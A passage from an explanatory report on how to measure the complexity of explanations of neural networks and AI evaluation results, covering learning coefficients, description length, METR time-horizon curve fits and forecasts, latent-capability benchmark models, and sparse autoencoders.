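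−ln(marginal likelihood) ≈ −ln(likelihood at the best weights) + λ ln *n*

where *n* is the number of observations and λ is the learning coefficient. In a regular model, where no weights are redundant, λ is half the number of parameters, and doubling both sides gives BIC. In a singular model λ can be much smaller.

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, explain λ using the volume of weight settings that are near the best one and have an error within a small amount ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly as ε to the power λ, so halving ε takes about λ more bits of precision in the weights. In their two-weight examples, λ is 1, the regular value, for the error surface *w*₁² + *w*₂², but only 1/4 for *w*₁²*w*₂⁴, because the error there stays close to zero across a wide region around both axes.

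The second surface arises in a very small network that multiplies its input by *w*₁ and then twice by *w*₂. Only the overall slope, *w*₁*w*₂², affects the output. If the true slope is 3, the weights (3, 1), (12, 0.5) and (0.75, 2) all give the same function, as does every other point on the curve *w*₁*w*₂² = 3. One of the two dimensions is redundant, so λ is 1/2. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (Graziani, 2026) proves a general version for certain points of polynomial networks, where λ is half the difference between the number of parameters and the dimension of the architecture's symmetries. If the true slope is zero, the error surface is the one with λ = 1/4.

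| Two-weight model | λ | Factor by which the penalty divides the likelihood when *n* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Both weights matter separately | 1 | 10,000 |
| Only the slope matters, true slope not zero | 1/2 | 100 |
| Only the slope matters, true slope zero | 1/4 | 10 |

BIC would apply the first row's penalty to all three. The last two rows describe the same network with the same weights to fit, so the network's complexity depends partly on the data it is learning from.

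*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) gives an example closer to interpretability research, a small network that has to represent six features in two dimensions. One solution arranges five features as a pentagon, with λ = 7 and a loss of 0.069. Another arranges all six as a hexagon, with λ = 8.5 and a loss of 0.048. The formula favours the pentagon when there is little data and the hexagon when there is more, because the benefit of the hexagon's lower loss grows with *n* while the penalty for its higher λ grows only with ln *n*.

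The learning coefficient does not address Piantadosi's trick, though. It can lower BIC's penalty but never raise it, so a formula with one constant still has a λ of at most 1/2. If a researcher measures the same 1,000 points repeatedly, *n* grows but the 8,000 bits in the constant do not. Those bits are among the terms that the penalty leaves out, which is the weakness of BIC that Rougier and Priebe warned about.

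### Every measure depends on a language

The number of parameters in an explanation depends on how the explanation is written. For example, interleaving the digits of ten angles combines them into one constant, and a formula can separate the digits to recover all ten angles exactly. Sterkenburg and colleagues regard any choice of parameters as an encoding, and no encoding as more correct than another.

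The length of the shortest program seems to escape this problem because of the invariance theorem. For any two general-purpose programming languages, there is a constant *c* such that the shortest programs for any object differ in length by at most *c* bits between the two. This is because a program in the first language will run in the second if it is preceded by an interpreter for the first language written in the second, and the interpreter's length does not depend on the object.

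The theorem guarantees that the two languages rank a pair of objects in the same order if their shortest programs differ in length by more than 2*c* bits. When the shortest programs are very long, the choice of language also changes their length by a negligible percentage. But *c* can be large, and the theorem does not guarantee the order of pairs that are closer together.

Explanations of networks are often short enough for this to matter. For the network that counts ones, the shortest programs were about 170 bits for the stored table and 310 for the rotating signal. A new language could print the rotating-signal explanation when given the program "0" and, for any program starting with "1", run the rest in the old language. In the new language, the rotating signal takes 1 bit and the table about 171, so the ranking reverses. The new language can express everything the old one could, and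 the theorem still holds, with a *c* of roughly 310 bits.

Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, acknowledges that on finite data someone could choose a language to suit any measure of simplicity. Musat credits Ebtekar and colleagues with a proposed remedy, which is to measure program length given access to all the information that already existed. This rules out a language invented for the purpose, but researchers still have to agree on what was known. Musat's theorem also does not imply that shorter explanations are more likely to be true, and it does not apply to lengths in bits that a researcher calculates in a restricted vocabulary.

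Philosophers disagree about how damaging this is. Daniel Herrmann argued in 2020 that results linking short rules to accurate prediction do not justify Occam's razor, and he constructed "anti-Occam" algorithms to show it. Keinath-Esmail and Louis replied in 2025 that those algorithms are ill-defined. Shalizi is sympathetic to much of their reply but rejects that charge, because the original algorithms also depend on a choice of representation, as the anti-Occam ones do.

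### More parameters than data

Statisticians long expected a model with more parameters than observations to predict badly, because it would fit the noise. *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that this often fails to happen. It reproduces an example in which polynomials of degree 1, 3, 20 and 1,000 are fitted to noisy data from a cubic curve. The straight line is too rigid and the degree-20 curve swings wildly, but the degree-1,000 curve predicts about as well as the cubic. Error falls, rises and falls again as parameters are added, a pattern called double descent.

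Dubova and colleagues distinguish two kinds of parsimony. A model is parsimonious by constraints if it can match few patterns of data, and parsimonious by components if it has few meaningful parts. Quantum electrodynamics has many theoretical components but makes extremely precise predictions, so it is parsimonious only by constraints. Neither kind reliably makes a model easy to understand. A model with a single parameter can draw an elephant, but that parameter is very hard to interpret. A model with many parameters can be fairly clear if only a few respond to any given input. They conclude that scientists should sometimes start with a complex model and compress it later.

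Defenders of parsimony can reply to double descent that the degree-1,000 polynomial counts against them only if complexity means the number of coefficients. Infinitely many such polynomials pass through the same points, and the fitting procedure picks a smooth one. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe a 2023 analysis by Curth and colleagues, who measured complexity by effective parameters in several examples of double descent. The second descent disappeared, leaving the traditional curve in which error falls and then rises. Curth and colleagues did not examine deep neural networks, so the reply is incomplete for the models this report is about.

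Dubova and colleagues largely accept the point about fitting, and suggest judging the parsimony of the whole modelling process. Their evidence therefore gives less support to adding mechanisms to an explanation by hand, because a researcher doing that has no procedure that reliably picks the smooth option. Dubova and colleagues also leave open how well models with many parameters predict in entirely new settings. An explanation of a network has to predict in such settings whenever somebody intervenes on the network.

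### Why networks that fit noise still predict well

The networks themselves raise a similar puzzle, called benign interpolation, in which a model fits its training data perfectly, errors included, and still does well on new cases. In 2017 Zhang and colleagues trained image classifiers on photographs with randomly assigned labels. The networks fitted these labels almost perfectly, though the labels were unrelated to the images, and the same kinds of network predicted well when trained on the real labels. If training could reach only a small set of functions, it would have failed on the random labels, so small capacity cannot explain the success on the real ones.

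Several researchers propose that training tends to find simple functions among the many that fit the training data perfectly. Mikhail Belkin describes this as choosing the smoothest function and calls it "a very pure form of Occam's razor". Andrew Gordon Wilson describes it as a bias towards short programs.

The new accounts rely on the simplicity of the individual function that training selects, but Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects this simplicity to accurate prediction. The classical theorems connect accurate prediction to the capacity of a set of functions. Calling the function "simple" makes a substantive assumption about the data look like a familiar principle. The assumption may also hold only in some domains. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite Teney and colleagues, who found that the bias of standard networks suits image classification but not tabular data.

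The strongest defence of parsimony comes from compression bounds, which guarantee good predictions for an individual network if it fits the data and has a short description. Some of these bounds give useful numbers for real networks. Sterkenburg and colleagues answer that the bounds are useful only when the networks that fit happen to be compressible in the chosen language, which is again a fact about the data. That seems right, but it weakens the defence less than it might seem, because anyone can check whether a given network compresses, even if no theorem guarantees it in general.

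Musat adds a theorem about what "simple" could mean for a network. Weight decay, a common training technique, pushes weights towards zero. For networks that apply the same layers repeatedly and store weights at fixed precision, Musat proved that the smallest total weight that can compute a function is asymptotically equal to *K*/log₂ *K*, in suitable units, where *K* is the length of the function's shortest program. This ties small weights to short programs only for the network with the smallest total weight, and the theorem does not show that ordinary training finds that network.

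### A simple network is not a simple explanation

Even if training favours simple functions, a short explanation of a trained network may still be false. The network that counts ones computes a very simple function, which can be written as a one-line program. It would compute the same function whether it used ten rotating detectors or a stored table of 1,024 answers, so we cannot infer which mechanism it uses from the simplicity of the function.

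Measures based on the weights are slightly more useful. *Patterning* (2026) notes that the learning coefficient, λ, determines which of several algorithms with equal loss Bayesian learning will favour. If networks with rotating detectors had a lower λ than networks with tables, a researcher would have some reason to expect detectors before looking inside. That reason would belong in the explanation's prior probability, but it would be weak because ordinary training is not Bayesian learning. Silencing a detector would be a much better test.

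Researchers can estimate λ for a large network without any explanation of its behaviour. Lau and colleagues do this by randomly nudging the weights around their trained values and measuring how much the loss rises. They trained ResNet18, an image classifier, with different settings and found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all lowered the estimate and raised accuracy on new images. This is good evidence that training choices affect how complex a network becomes, but it does not identify any feature or circuit in the classifiers.

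A network can also be simple by the standards of networks and still have no short explanation. If the shortest program for a function is a million bits long, Musat's theorem puts the smallest total weight, for the kind of network it covers, at about 50,000 units. A completely faithful explanation of that smallest network's behaviour would still need about a million bits. The random-label experiment gives a more extreme case. Reproducing random labels for 50,000 images in ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, however the network stores them, so any much shorter explanation must get many of the labels wrong. This network can have the same architecture and training method as one that learned the real labels and differ only in its training data. A researcher therefore cannot infer from a general preference for simplicity in training that a particular network has a short explanation.

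## Curves fitted to AI evaluation results

Some explanations of how AI models behave are formulas that researchers fit to the test scores of many models, without making any claim about the inside of the networks. Researchers can easily judge how flexible such a formula is by counting its constants, and they can check its predictions against each new model.

The best-known example comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on software tasks and gave the same tasks to AI agents, which are models that can carry out a task on a computer by themselves. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a one-hour horizon therefore completes about half of the tasks that take a person an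 hour, however long the model itself takes.

### Two constants per model

METR assumes that a model's success rate falls with task length along a logistic curve:

success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and the slope β sets how quickly success falls as *t* increases. METR fits *h* and β separately for each model. The 80% horizon is *h* × 4^(−1/β), so it is a quarter of the 50% horizon when β is 1 and closer to the 50% horizon when β is larger.

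Most of the problems with these fits have come from the slope, β. In a review of its own modelling choices, METR (2026) reports that until March 2026 its fitting procedure applied a penalty proportional to β², which pulled every slope towards zero. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Such penalties are a standard protection against overfitting, but they treat zero as the simplest value. A slope of zero would implausibly mean that a model does equally well on one-minute and ten-hour tasks.

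METR also tried pulling the slopes towards their average, and predictions for unseen tasks kept improving as the pull got stronger. At the limit, all models share one slope. This version predicted better than the alternatives when METR left out one family of related tasks at a time, fitted the curves to the rest and predicted the results on the missing family. METR had already used an average slope for a different reason in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). Some benchmarks publish only one overall score per model, which is not enough to determine two constants.

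Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, repeated the comparison with 26 models and 228 tasks. The shared slope needs 27 constants instead of 52, and it predicted held-out results better on 11 of 12 measures. The logistic curve assumes that a task's difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. When they replaced that straight line with a curve shared by all the models, predictions improved on all 12 measures. METR had earlier fitted a separate curve for each model and gained nothing, so the benefit of the extra constants seems to depend on fitting them to all 26 models' results. On the shared curve, difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

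AIC and BIC would penalise extra constants too little if a researcher counted every attempt at a task as a separate observation. METR usually runs a model eight times on each task, and Nguyen and Fithian found that all the attempts at a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if attempts were independent. Counting eight attempts that usually have the same result as eight observations greatly inflates any improvement in fit, but raises BIC's penalty per constant only from 5.4 (the natural logarithm of 228 tasks) to 7.5 (the natural logarithm of 1,824 attempts).

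### A constant failure rate

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a curve with one constant per model. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. To finish a two-hour task it must get through two one-hour stretches, so its chance of success is the square of its chance on a one-hour task. Success then halves every time the task gets longer by a fixed amount *T*:

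success = 2^(−t/T)

*T* is the 50% horizon, and it works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. The 80% horizon is the *t* for which 2^(−t/T) = 0.8, so it equals *T* × log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32 *T*. The 99% horizon is *T* × log₂(1/0.99), or about 0.014 *T*. A model with a 50% horizon of one hour would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to 52 seconds.

Ord judged that an exponential decay curve fitted about as well as METR's, and thought it more plausible beforehand because it is the simplest survival curve. He suggested that success rates might follow this curve because long tasks are chains of subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the whole task. METR's data could not confirm this, since they record only whether an agent finished a task. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), a test on maths puzzles, found that exponential decay and METR's curve ranked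 models in nearly the same order.

The predicted ratio of 0.32 is easy to compare with reported horizons.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 estimate | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, March 2026 estimate | 55 min | 20 min | 0.36 |
| GPT-5 | 137 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | about 70 min | 0.10 |

Ord used the first row and considered its value of 0.25 close enough to the predicted 0.32, given the noise. The second row, which *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) takes from METR, is above the prediction. The GPT-5 figures come from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, and the last row is derived from METR's review. The values for the two newer models are well below 0.32.

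These ratios are weaker evidence than they look, because METR reads the 80% horizon off the fitted logistic curve instead of measuring it directly. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks, and the curve can fit those failures only by becoming shallower. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its 80% horizon nearly doubled, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 even though the altered results were strictly better. The 80% horizon also depends on how it is defined. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, puts the 80% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 21 minutes for tasks of typical difficulty for their length, but at 0.8 minutes for a task picked at random, because some tasks are far harder than others of the same length.

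### Does the failure rate change during a task?

Hamilton (2026) tested Ord's proposal by adding a second constant, *k*, which lets the failure rate change as the task goes on:

success = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

This is the Weibull curve from survival analysis, which is the same as Ord's curve when *k* is 1. The failure rate falls over the course of a task if *k* is below 1 and rises if *k* is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of *k* were below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. He also compared the Weibull curve with METR's logistic curve using BIC, and each curve had the better BIC for seven models. Both curves have two constants per model, so the BIC penalties cancel and the comparison depends only on fit.

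The table below gives all three curves the same 50% horizon, 59 minutes.

| Curve | Constants | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a four-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 1 | 19 min | 51 seconds | 6% |
| Logistic, β = 1 | 2 | 15 min | 36 seconds | 20% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 2 | 9 min | 3 seconds | 20% |

The two-constant curves agree on the four-hour task, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of twelve. Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 easy tasks if failure rates are around 0.01%.

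Ord accepted Hamilton's result in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he writes that the better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since the Weibull curve includes his own as a special case. He changed his mind because *k* was significantly below 1 for every model. But the models are not fully separate tests, because they all attempted the same tasks, and something peculiar to those tasks could have lowered every estimate of *k* at once.

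Differences in difficulty between tasks would make the failure rate seem to fall with time even if it were constant on every task. Suppose a model's success rate halves with every 20 minutes of task length on half of the tasks and with every three hours on the other half. On one-hour tasks it succeeds 12.5% and 79% of the time, or 46% on average. On two-hour tasks it succeeds 1.6% and 63% of the time, or 32% on average, while a single constant failure rate would predict 46% squared, or 21%. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

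*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that whenever the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon or less, as it is for GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, exactly the same logistic curve can come from a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates or from a mixture of tasks with rising failure rates. More data of the same kind cannot distinguish these explanations, because their predictions for it are identical.

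Repeated attempts at the same task provide more information. If the failure rate is constant, the share of one-hour tasks that a model completes twice in a row should equal the share of equally demanding two-hour tasks it completes once, because the total risk is the same (both shares are 32% in the example above). By the same reasoning, the 50% horizon for succeeding four times in a row should be a quarter as long as the horizon for succeeding once. Zhao cites Merlet Echavarría's analysis of METR's data, in which this horizon was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. In Zhao's model, that corresponds to a *k* of about 1.6, which means that the failure rate rises during a task.

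This calculation assumes that the first hour of a two-hour task is no harder than a one-hour task. Zhao tested the assumption by giving a small open model, Qwen3-8B, chains of simple arithmetic. The model got all the steps of a 24-step chain right in 697 of 800 attempts, but got the same steps right in only 573 of 800 when they began a 48-step chain. The gap was larger for a second model, gpt-oss-20b, with chains of 48 and 96 steps. Most of the effect on Qwen3-8B seemed to come from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. The assumption therefore fails for these chains, but METR's data cannot be used to test it for software tasks because no task appears in the data at two lengths. Analysts have inferred both a falling and a rising failure rate from METR's results, depending on what they assumed about the tasks.

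### Explaining the trend

METR also plots the 50% horizon of each leading model against its release date. In 2025 the points lay close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so horizons had grown exponentially, doubling about every seven months since 2019. A straight line has two constants, fewer than other explanations of the trend.

An exponential with a break in 2024 has four parameters: a starting level, two growth rates and the date of the break. METR's original report mentioned that time horizons might have begun doubling every three to five months in 2024, but *METR Time Horizons* notes that only six data points supported this. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gave doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025, which looks more like a gradual acceleration than a single break. The estimates also depend on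 the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) revised its task suite in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

For the 15 leading models in METR's 2025 data, BIC would favour adding a break to the fitted line only if the break reduced the total squared error by at least 30%. This threshold is lenient, because the researcher can put the break wherever it best fits the noise.

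Moss compared four smooth trends on METR's newer data: an exponential with two constants, two trends with three constants each that allow faster-than-exponential growth, and a levelling-off curve with four. Their estimated accuracy on held-out results was almost identical, but their forecasts differed. The exponential reaches one-month tasks in September 2028 on average and 125-year tasks in July 2032, while one of the faster trends reaches them in November 2027 and December 2029. Moss did not fit a trend with a break, although a kink is visible when the older models are included.

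In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the data supported a plateau equally well. They fitted an S-curve with three constants to 15 leading models and found that its turning point, after which growth slows, had already passed in June 2025. The S-curve's average squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. The comparison is unfair, as they acknowledge, because they fitted and scored the S-curve on the horizons themselves, while METR had fitted its exponential to their logarithms. The few longest horizons therefore dominated the error.

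They also proposed a mechanism in which base models and reasoning training each follow an S-curve and the two curves multiply. They proved that a product of staggered S-curves can keep growing roughly exponentially until the last one flattens. On this view, exponential progress continues only while new breakthroughs arrive. This is a plausible account of technology but a very flexible one, because if a predicted plateau doesn't occur, anyone can add another breakthrough with its own constants.

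Results from 2026 allow a better comparison than any of these fits. In November, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. The first two forecasts in the table start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59-minute horizon in February 2025 and run for 20 months.

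| Explanation | Constants | Forecast | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exponential, doubling every 7 months | 2 | 7 hours at 50% | about 40 hours |
| Break in 2024, then doubling every 3 to 5 months | 4 | 16 to 100 hours at 50% | about 40 hours |
| Faster than exponential, as in *AI 2027* | at least 3 | 4 hours at 80% by the end of 2025 | about 70 minutes in early 2026 |
| S-curve with a turning point in June 2025 | 3 | never much above 5 hours at 50% | about 40 hours |

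A commenter replying to tdo read the third forecast off the graph in *AI 2027*, a forecasting scenario. The last forecast follows from the shape of the curve, which levels off at twice its height at the turning point. GPT-5 appeared two months after the turning point with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the ceiling cannot be much higher than five hours.

The forecasts from the original exponential and the S-curve were both much too low. Adjusting by hand for the recent speed-up was not enough either. In January, Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, somewhat above the long-run trend, but by March already considered that far too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The curve with a break did best, though its forecast range was so wide that the result was likely to fall within it. *METR Time Horizons* attributed the faster pace to reinforcement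 learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, but there was no sign of this by November.

A milder faster-than-exponential trend remains possible. The doubling time of 3.6 months is shorter than the 4.3 months Moss estimated early in the year, but METR changed its tasks in between. Any of these trends applies only to tasks like METR's. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on tasks that call for judgment, and that models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's.

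### Sudden jumps and the choice of metric

How fast models seem to improve depends on which measure the researcher plots. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines a model's horizon as the longest task on which it is more reliable than METR's human testers. By that measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period.

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small language models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well, and called these abilities emergent. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that most of the jumps came from the scoring. For example, if a model gets a point for a sum only when all ten digits of the answer are right, a steady rise in its accuracy on each digit from 50% to 90% and then to 99% lifts its score from 0.1% to 35% and then to 90%.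 When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 partial credit on arithmetic, the improvement became smooth.

Ord's curve has the same form, with minutes in place of digits. If a model's half-life grew steadily from one hour to two, four and eight, its success rate on eight-hour tasks would rise from 0.4% to 6%, 25% and 50%. Someone who tested only eight-hour tasks might think the ability had appeared suddenly.

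The scoring explanation is simpler because it needs only a smooth trend and the scoring rule, while an explanation based on real jumps needs a fitted threshold for every task. The researcher chose the scoring rule and can change it to see whether the jump disappears.

Defenders of emergence answered that users often need the whole answer to be right, so a jump in exact answers matters even if it has a smooth cause. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by how well they predicted text in pretraining rather than by size. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until the prediction error fell below a certain level, even with scoring that gave partial credit. Schaeffer and colleagues found in the same year that multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast because they depend on how much probability a model assigns to each particular wrong option, which need not change smoothly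 with size. Scoring explains many of the jumps reported in 2022, but this does not mean that progress will be smooth on every task.

### One hidden number per model

A researcher can avoid relying on any single test by assuming that each model has one overall level of capability, which nobody observes directly, and estimating it from many benchmarks at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use the formula

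score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is a slope for the benchmark. All three are fitted. The formula comes from item response theory, which examiners use to estimate students' ability from tests of different difficulty. METR's curve is a close relative. As Kwa and colleagues explain, the main difference is that METR takes difficulty from human working time and does not fit it to the models' results.

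Fitting the difficulties lets researchers combine very different benchmarks, but the resulting numbers have no natural unit. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction. Human time gives METR's horizons a unit, although it may matter less than it appears to. Nguyen and Fithian estimated a latent ability for each of their 26 models, then stretched and shifted the scale. Their chart nearly matched METR's original, and the match was closer than with their own improved time horizons.

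With 100 models and 40 benchmarks, the single-capability explanation has 178 adjustable constants for up to 4,000 scores, so it compresses the results considerably. But the number of scores is partly a matter of convention. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without revealing anything new about the models.

The assumption of a single capability has testable consequences. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) shows that if a model's total score captures everything the questions reveal about its ability, there is only one underlying ability and every pair of questions should be positively correlated across models. The paper uses this prediction to find faulty questions, since a question that better models get wrong more often may have an incorrect answer key. But a question can also break the pattern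 because it measures a different ability. If researchers delete every such question, the remaining data will support a single capability whether or not it is the right explanation.

The data are compatible with a second ability. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) estimates one number per model from many benchmarks, with a typical error equivalent to about 11 percentage points on a benchmark where the model is expected to score 50%. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees, including the two that lead Epoch's capability index. That index is based on the method of Ho and colleagues. The tasks may require an ability that the index doesn't measure, or they may just be harder than the benchmarks, in which case a single capability could explain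 the results.

A second factor gives each model another unobserved number and each benchmark another slope. In the example with 100 models, this adds 136 constants, so the fit is bound to improve. The extra constants are justified only if they help predict scores that the researcher left out. For example, a model's unexpectedly low score on one set of judgment tasks might predict a low score on another set. Random errors on one benchmark would not predict scores on another.

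A second factor that passes this test still has no fixed interpretation. A researcher could call the two numbers "coding" and "judgment", or replace them with their sum and difference and adjust the slopes to match. Both versions predict exactly the same scores, so researchers cannot tell from benchmark results alone which pair of abilities, if either, corresponds to anything inside the models.

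## Description length as a measure of an explanation's complexity

Description length measures an explanation's complexity by the number of bits needed to write it down, rather than by the number of its parts. Counting parts is easy for a curve fitted to benchmark scores, which has only a handful of constants. But an explanation of what happens inside a network may have thousands of parts of very different sizes, so counting them reveals little about its complexity.

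The minimum description length (MDL) principle charges for mistakes too. Imagine a sender who has to transmit some data exactly. The sender states an explanation, then adds whatever corrections the receiver needs to recover the data from it:

total cost = bits to state the explanation + bits to correct its errors

The best explanation is the one with the lowest total number of bits. For the network that counts ones, the rotating-signal explanation took 380 bits to state. If it got 10 of the 1,024 answers wrong, the sender would need about 10 more bits to give the number of errors and 78 to identify them, for a total of 468. A refinement that fixed all ten errors would be worth adding only if it took fewer than 88 bits. Listing the ten exceptions at 10 bits each would take 100 bits, which is too many. A backup detector would take 36 bits, so it would be worth adding if it worked. It would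 take the same number of bits whether or not anybody had found one in the network.

For large samples, the total description length is about half the BIC, converted to bits, because *n* observations justify only about ½ log₂ *n* bits of precision for each fitted constant. *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning* (2011) points out that MDL uses a model as a tool for encoding data, without assuming anything about where the data came from.

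### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers have applied MDL to networks mostly through sparse autoencoders, which address the problem that a single neuron often responds in several unrelated contexts. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) describes the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own pattern of activation across many neurons. These patterns overlap, so features share neurons.

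Researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a separate model, to find these patterns. For example, one layer of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, produces 768 activations for each token (a word or word fragment), and an autoencoder for that layer might have a dictionary of 25,000 features.

1. The encoder computes a weighted sum of the 768 activations for each feature, adds a constant and replaces negative results with zero. Perhaps 65 of the 25,000 results are above zero, and these are the strengths of the active features.
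2. The decoder stores a pattern of 768 numbers for every feature. It multiplies the pattern of each active feature by its strength and adds up the results.
3. Training compares this sum with the original activations and adjusts the encoder and decoder to make the following loss small.

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

Here *x* is the list of original activations, *x̂* is the reconstruction and *h* is the list of strengths. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second term is the sum of the strengths multiplied by a constant λ, and it pushes most strengths to zero. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives this as the standard form. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate each feature and try to say what it stands for.

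Ordinary autoencoders compress data by representing it as a short list of numbers. As *Position* (2025) explains, a sparse autoencoder may use a list longer than the original data, provided nearly all of its entries are zero. Whether this counts as compression depends on how we measure the list's size.

### The cost of naming a feature

The usual measure of simplicity for sparse autoencoders is the average number of active features per token. It is a count of entities, and it ignores the size of the dictionary. Picking out one feature from a dictionary of *D* takes log₂ *D* bits, so every active feature costs more to name when the dictionary is larger. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, give a simple upper limit on the cost per token:

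description length ≤ L₀ × (B + log₂ D)

L₀ is the number of active features and *B* is the number of bits for each strength.

Suppose *B* is 7. With 40 active features from a dictionary of 1,024, the description length is 40 × (7 + 10), or 680 bits. A dictionary of about a million features might reconstruct the same activations equally well with only 30 active, but the description length would be 30 × (7 + 20), or 810 bits. The explanation from the larger dictionary is simpler by the count of active features, but its description is 19% longer. It would be shorter only with at most 25 active features.

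Ayonrinde and colleagues compared a real sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 with two extremes.

| Description of one token's activations | Numbers or features stated | Dictionary size | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 768 | none | 5,376 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| One entry for every possible 128-token text | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | about 2,006 |

*Interpretability as Compression* gives the last figure as 13,993 bits. In the comments on a blog version, a co-author explained that they had multiplied the 1,999 bits of the index by the 7 bits of the strength, whereas their formula adds the two, which gives 2,006. The sparse autoencoder has the shortest description on either figure, but the last row is longer than the raw activations at 13,993 bits and shorter at 2,006. The comparison favours the sparse autoencoder, as its authors acknowledge, because its reconstruction captures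 only 93% of the variance in the activations, while the other two rows lose nothing.

None of these figures includes the dictionary, which the receiver needs to turn features back into activations. The sender transmits it only once, so Ayonrinde and colleagues assume enough data to make its bits per token negligible. At 8 bits per number, the GPT-2 dictionary takes about 154 million bits. That is 0.15 bits per token over a billion tokens, but 1,536 bits per token over 100,000 tokens, which is more than the features themselves take. For the dictionary in the last row, no amount of data would make the bits per token negligible. Leaving out the dictionary therefore favours large dictionaries, although the formula still penalises them.

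### Choosing a dictionary by its description length

Ayonrinde and colleagues propose MDL-SAE, which minimises description length instead of sparsity. The researcher fixes the largest acceptable error, trains autoencoders of many sizes that stay within it, and rounds the feature strengths as coarsely as the error limit allows. The researcher then calculates the average bits per input for each autoencoder, accounting for how often each feature is active, and keeps the one with the shortest description.

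One experiment trained autoencoders directly on MNIST images of handwritten digits, rather than on a network's activations, and used about 5 bits to record the strength of each active feature. Small dictionaries needed many active features per image, and the features were dots and fragments that could belong to almost any digit. Very large dictionaries needed few active features, but these looked like whole digits copied from the dataset, and specifying which ones were active took many bits. The shortest description came from a dictionary of intermediate size whose features were pen strokes that several digits share. Strokes are a sensible way to describe handwriting, and nobody had specified them in advance.

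Ayonrinde and colleagues require "independent additivity", meaning that a reader can understand each feature separately and add up the results, because a short description can still be unreadable. A decoder in which features change one another's effects might give even shorter descriptions, but 25,000 features form over 300 million pairs, and nobody could learn how each pair interacts.

Description length also gives a rule for feature splitting, in which larger dictionaries break features into finer ones. Some splits are informative, such as dividing "mathematical terminology" into branches of mathematics, but others are not. For example, a dictionary from 2023 contained dozens of features for the letter P in different contexts.

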